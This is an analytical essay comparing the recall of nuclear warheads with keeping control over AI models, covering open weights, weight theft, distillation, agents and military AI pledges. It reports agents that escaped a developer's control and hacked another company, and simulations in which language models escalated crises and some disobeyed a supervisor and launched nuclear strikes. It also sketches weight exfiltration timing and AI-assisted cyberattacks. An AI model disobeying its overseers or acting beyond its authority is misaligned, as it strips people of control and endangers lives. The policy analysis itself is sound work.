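| Published weights | Each person running a copy, or whoever supplies that person's computers | Nothing |
| Stolen weights | The thief, or whoever supplies the thief's computers | Nothing, unless police find every copy |
| A model trained on another model's answers | The company that trained it | Nothing, though the original developer can close the accounts that collected the answers |
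| Agents on users' machines that rely on a hosted model | The developer and each user | The model, but not what the agents have already done |
| Agents on users' machines with their own copy of a model | Each user | Nothing |
| Autonomous weapons | The armed forces that own them, while communications work | The machines, if they receive the order and obey it |

### Published weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up custody deliberately. The developer can remove the weights from its own site, but anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model and post copies elsewhere.

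Cheney pointed out in 1991 that if Moscow kept control of 99 per cent of 25,000 warheads, 250 would still be loose. If 25,000 people had downloaded a model and 99 per cent deleted it on request, 250 copies would remain, but their owners could replace all the deleted ones within days. Recalling most of the copies would therefore achieve almost nothing, even though recalling the same share of warheads would remove most of the danger.

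A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up most of its control over how the model is used. Anthropic's new classifier could settle the dispute over Fable 5 because Anthropic ran the classifier on computers it controlled. With an open-weight model, the user decides whether to run a classifier and can retrain the model to stop it refusing requests.

Many users want a model that nobody can take away. Fable 5's customers lost access for 19 days because of one letter from the commerce secretary. People running an open-weight model on their own machines could not have lost it that way. No army saw it as an advantage if headquarters could not recall its nuclear artillery shells. A government that tried to restrict open-weight models would face opposition from people who had done nothing wrong and had chosen these models partly so that no government could take them away.

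The best current evidence of harm comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use programs that let an AI model carry out an attack over many steps. Security testers originally wrote these programs to probe their clients' defences, and attackers combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

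The centre sees Artex more often than any other program. Attackers reportedly used it to break into the European Commission's systems in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The centre named five others and said that particular tools "come and go".

No developer can switch off the open models used in these attacks, so this is a real loss of control, and it has victims. But the centre did not say how many of the attackers used open models and how many bought access to hosted ones, which a developer can still cut off. It also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and the tools gave them no capability they could not have had otherwise. They mainly gained speed, persistence and lower costs. In the centre's view, ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

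Moscow feared the theft of even one warhead because one could destroy a city. The attacks Britain has reported are more like a rise in burglary, and most governments respond to burglary by telling people to fit better locks. NATO likewise tightened security when activists got into its air bases. Reports like Britain's are unlikely to make anyone stop publishing models, though a disaster caused by an open-weight model might.

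### Stolen weights and imitated models

If someone steals a warhead from a depot, the next inventory should show that it is missing. But a thief who copies an AI model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer has to notice the copying itself.

That could be hard, because a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy out the whole file in a little over two hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take about nine days. Like a lock on a warhead, the limit would only delay the thief, giving guards time to respond.

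A rival can also get much of a model's ability by distillation, without access to the weights. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

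Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has an interest in its own account, and outsiders can't easily measure how much of a model's skill came from another model's answers.

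Distillation is closer to reverse engineering than to stealing a nuclear shell. The original developer can look for suspicious accounts and close them, but the new model keeps whatever it has already learned. The companies accused of distillation may also give the results away, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all published model weights. An American company could therefore keep its own weights perfectly secure and still have some of its model's abilities reproduced in a model that anyone can download.

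### Agents on many users' machines

An AI agent usually consists of a model, which decides what to do, and an ordinary program that carries out the decisions. The program may run on a user's laptop while the model runs in a data centre. In that case the developer can stop every agent at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If the model also runs on the user's machine, only the user can stop it.

A developer that can stop its agents still can't undo what they have done. Withdrawing a nuclear shell from a forward depot restores the earlier situation, because the shell does nothing until somebody fires it. An agent is useful because it is always doing something, so by the time its developer switches it off, it may have sent messages, changed files or revealed a password. The agents that OpenAI lost control of had already hacked another company.

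The attackers described by the British cyber centre can apparently use the same programs with either open models or resold access to hosted ones. If a developer finds a reseller and closes its accounts, the attackers can switch to an open model, which may be weaker but which nobody can switch off. Cutting off access is therefore more useful for the strongest models, which have no open equivalent yet, than for ordinary ones.

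### Human control in the armed forces

An army that uses autonomous weapons normally keeps physical custody of them, because its own soldiers store and launch them. But it can still lose control, for example if an enemy jams the link to a drone in flight or events move too fast for an officer to supervise it.

The clearest promises concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States declared that humans must take part in all critical decisions about using them, and Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment, according to The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024). Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A proposal in Breaking Defense (2025) would extend this agreement to other nuclear powers and have the United States and China work out how to implement and verify it.

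These promises leave out much of what AI could do around a nuclear decision. For example, a president may personally give the order based on a warning that an AI system has assembled and ranked. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2025) found no dedicated framework for governing AI in nuclear systems.

The rules for other weapons are looser. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not require a person to approve each attack. Chinese experts have begun to define "meaningful human control" more precisely, but the Americans don't use the term, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). Experts from the two countries had been trying to write a shared glossary in unofficial talks but had not finished it by October 2025.

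Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After their September summit in Washington, the Chinese state news agency published a list of eight outcomes, reproduced in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The list contains nothing about human control of weapons.

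At the November talks in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that the two leaders had agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in different ways, using the administration's term "SI", for "super intelligence":

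- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These three versions are different rules. Suppose a general orders an attack and sends a hundred drones that then choose their own targets. The attack satisfies the last version because a human launched it, but it breaks the first because no human took part in choosing the targets. Whether it breaks the middle one depends on what "autonomous" and "major" mean.

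The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's account did include the principle that AI should be "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but that is much vaguer than a rule about military operations. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

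Bush's 1991 pledges were not legally binding either, but he named the kinds of weapons he meant, and Cheney signed the first orders the next morning. The Shenzhen understanding is not specific enough for an American officer who wanted to follow it to know what to change.

### Weapons that may not obey

The best argument that fear could restrain AI is that owners dislike powerful tools that may not obey them. Fear of losing control was enough to make the Soviet command empty its depots in the Caucasus and to make OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither needed a treaty or a rival's consent.

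Armed forces have at least as much reason for caution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. In the earlier experiments, all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a later set with twelve models, some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Both sets used models that are now old, and simulations may not predict behavior in a real war, but commanders would not want to find out during a real crisis whether newer models behave better.

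However, armies sometimes use weapons they can't recall. Soldiers can't control a land mine once they have laid it, and armies laid millions of them. Most countries have since banned anti-personnel mines, mainly because they harm civilians, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. Generals evidently accept a weapon they can't recall if it is useful and more likely to hurt somebody else. Fear of losing control should therefore restrain them most where a malfunction could endanger their own country, as a mistaken nuclear launch would.

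The fear may also fade as the systems improve. Moscow could not make its depots in the Caucasus safe by redesigning the warheads, so it had to move the warheads. A developer whose model misbehaves can train a better one. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of shelving its predecessor. Such improvement is good if the new model is more reliable, but it means fear of disobedience is more likely to delay the deployment of AI agents than to prevent it.

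Keeping a human in charge may not be enough to prevent accidents. In the 2019 paper *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence*, Maas drew three lessons from nuclear history. Two are encouraging: established norms can slow the spread of a weapon, and organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. The third is that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that are bound to happen eventually in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Maas therefore concluded that assurances of meaningful human control are largely inadequate.

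Fujimoto and Benz cite a case in which human control worked. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov helped because he had time to think and was willing to distrust the machine. An officer who must approve hundreds of targets an hour has the same formal authority but much less time to judge each one.

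### An interest in the other side's control

In 1991 the United States wanted the Soviet Union to keep control of its warheads, although the two had been enemies for forty years. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that similar logic could apply to military AI. Each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their systems, because it would be in more danger from fully autonomous systems than from ones controlled by people it distrusts.

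This interest is strongest when an accident could look like an attack. If an American drone sank a Chinese ship because of a software fault, Beijing would want an explanation. With a human crew, investigators could question the people involved and offer assurances that it would not happen again. An AI system may fail in a way that its engineers can't explain, which would make any assurance less convincing. The communication channel agreed in September 2026 does not reduce the number of autonomous weapons, but it could help if officials use it before fighting starts and have something useful to say.

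A state will give up only so much to improve a rival's control. In its offer to Moscow, Washington promised to destroy artillery shells it no longer needed but kept its Tomahawks. In November 2026 it agreed with China on human control while tightening its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips, and Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. If he is right, each side gave up little by agreeing.

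The promises about nuclear weapons follow the same pattern. No nuclear power is known to want an AI system to decide on its own whether to launch a nuclear attack, so a government loses nothing by promising not to allow it. The promises may still be worth having, since a government could later come to want such a system, but they are weak evidence that it would give up a military use of AI that it valued.

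### How quickly a promise can spread

Unilateral steps can be very fast. Bush's officials prepared the September initiative in three weeks, and Anthropic switched off two models within hours. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied attempts to restrain weapons from antiquity onwards and concluded that an agreement's legal status seems to make little or no difference to its success. They write that the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from pursuing anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without a formal agreement.

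In the First World War, Germany unilaterally withdrew a bayonet with a saw-toothed back after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed soldiers they found carrying one. The German army acted to protect its own men, and it had plenty of other bayonets.

Getting the other side to follow can take longer. Gorbachev answered Bush in eight days because he already had reasons to act. The American declaration on nuclear weapons and AI came in 2022, and China did not agree to the same principle until 2024. In the meantime, The Diplomat wrote that Beijing might hesitate because the United States had already committed itself publicly, and so could seem to be coaxing China into a concession while giving nothing new in return. Unilateral steps generally invite the rival to follow but leave nothing to trade, so they work best when the rival already wants to do the same thing.

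According to Scharre and Lamberth, states mostly keep to such restraints because they fear that their adversaries will otherwise respond in kind. This requires states to see what their adversaries are doing, which is much harder with AI than with most weapons.

### Nothing to count or return

Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though the treaty banned only one. Experts built a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this case with AI, for which they know of no comparable measurement that would show in advance whether a system is likely to cause serious harm. Methods for examining the inside of a model are not yet reliable enough for experts everywhere to accept the results.

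The 1991 pledges also had no inspections, so a lack of verification does not rule out a similar withdrawal of AI. But Soviet custodians could at least check their warheads against a list of serial numbers. A developer can search its records for signs of copying, but no inventory can prove that nobody else has the weights.

This difference affects the owner's behaviour as well as other countries' trust. The Soviet General Staff could see unrest spreading near its depots and empty them in time. An AI company may see little cause for alarm before a theft and may not learn of it for months, if ever, so fear of losing custody may not prompt it to act in time.

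Armed forces could also lose control so gradually that they do not notice. Fujimoto and Benz argue that a military competing for speed will keep replacing human operators with faster and perhaps cheaper AI systems, until operations are too complicated for anyone to supervise properly. Each replacement may look sensible, and there may be no event like the August 1991 coup to make the danger obvious.

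### Useful systems with many owners

Scharre and Lamberth argue that military value matters most in whether states want to restrain a weapon. The different fates of the American shells and Tomahawks support their claim.

Most battlefield nuclear weapons were becoming less useful in 1991, while AI agents are becoming more useful. AI agents also have no good substitute. A howitzer without nuclear shells still fires conventional ones, but a company or army that gives up AI agents has to use people, who are slower and more expensive, or older software that can do less. This is probably the greatest difference between the two cases. In the nuclear cases, the owners could manage without the weapons they withdrew, and of the conditions for withdrawal, this is the one most clearly missing for AI.

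Bush and Gorbachev could also decide for almost everyone who had the weapons. AI has many more decision-makers, and most of them are private. In a 2023 comparison that Fujimoto and Benz summarise, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while competing companies lead that of AI. They added that AI is digital rather than physical, and changes so fast that the technology may be outdated by the time negotiators agree on rules for it.

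The number of owners matters most for published weights. If ten companies can build the same model and nine keep it private, the tenth can still release it to everyone. Anthropic gave a similar argument in February 2026 for dropping its commitments to pause. By contrast, each depot Moscow emptied in Georgia reduced the danger, whether or not anyone else emptied theirs.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may be a closer precedent than the nuclear treaties. Like AI, biological research is spread across governments and companies, many people can do it, and most of it has peaceful uses. Fujimoto and Benz say these features are why decades of negotiations failed to add formal verification to the convention, and they expect verification to be even harder for military AI.

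Nuclear arms control is not doing well either. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a 2024 paper from the Finnish research institute FIIA, described global arms control as at a low ebb, and New START has since expired.

### Acting before release

The usual reply to these objections is that owners should act before they lose control, because they can do little afterwards. The Soviet withdrawals support this, since moving warheads was safest early. For an AI developer, this means acting before it publishes a model's weights or ships the model to customers' machines.

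Scharre and Lamberth find that limiting a weapon early has advantages and drawbacks. Armed forces don't yet depend on a new weapon, and no officers have built careers around it, so they have less to give up. The US Army resisted losing its nuclear artillery after having it for more than thirty years. But nobody knows how valuable a new weapon will be, which makes some governments reluctant to renounce it. Early rules may also fail to cover how a weapon is later used. In 1899 governments banned projectiles filled with poison gas, but Germany later released gas from canisters.

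A company can also act early by releasing a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra. This works only for a limited time, because rivals can start distilling the model as soon as enough people have access. But even a few months' delay may be useful. According to Martin, David Chismon of the British cyber centre expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature. If that is right, giving defenders the strongest models first would let them repair some weaknesses before attackers get the same models.

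The most promising early limits on military AI are narrow. Scharre and Lamberth argue that a ban on all AI in warfare would be as hopeless as a nineteenth-century promise to fight without industry, and that nobody could say exactly what it covered. They think states may be able to agree to restrict specific uses, especially if the rules are simple. Past bans on whole weapons, such as poison gas, generally worked better than rules that allowed a weapon against some targets but not others. By this standard, a rule that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon is fairly clear, while a rule that a human must be involved in major military operations is too vague.

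Péczeli (2024) argues that governments should adapt arms control to manage competition in new technologies rather than to limit their development. Many such measures, like exchanging information or warning a rival about a military exercise, reduce the risk of misunderstanding without requiring anyone to give up a system. They would do little about copies of AI systems already in private hands.

### Limits on computing hardware

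Chips are the part of AI most like a warhead, because they are physical objects that governments can count. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence.

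Such limits affect some of the dangers much more than others. Training a leading model or running millions of agents at once takes an enormous number of chips, but running a single copy takes far fewer. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the eight in a standard server could hold the terabyte-sized model described earlier. A thief with one server could use it, though not on the scale of a large company. Chip controls also depend on having few suppliers. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and if it succeeds, American limits will matter less.

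Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting and monitoring computing power only for military AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely linked to danger in military systems than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test this. Their proposal would also need a way to tell a military data centre from a civilian one. The same chips can plan both deliveries and air strikes, and a government that wanted to cheat could rent computing power from a company.

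Data centre operators can do something close to recalling a large model. An operator that finds a customer running a stolen model, or using a published one to attack hospitals, can disconnect the customer within minutes. The file survives, but whoever has it must find other computers powerful enough to run it. This would not work for models small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and more models will be that small as developers learn to make small ones more capable.
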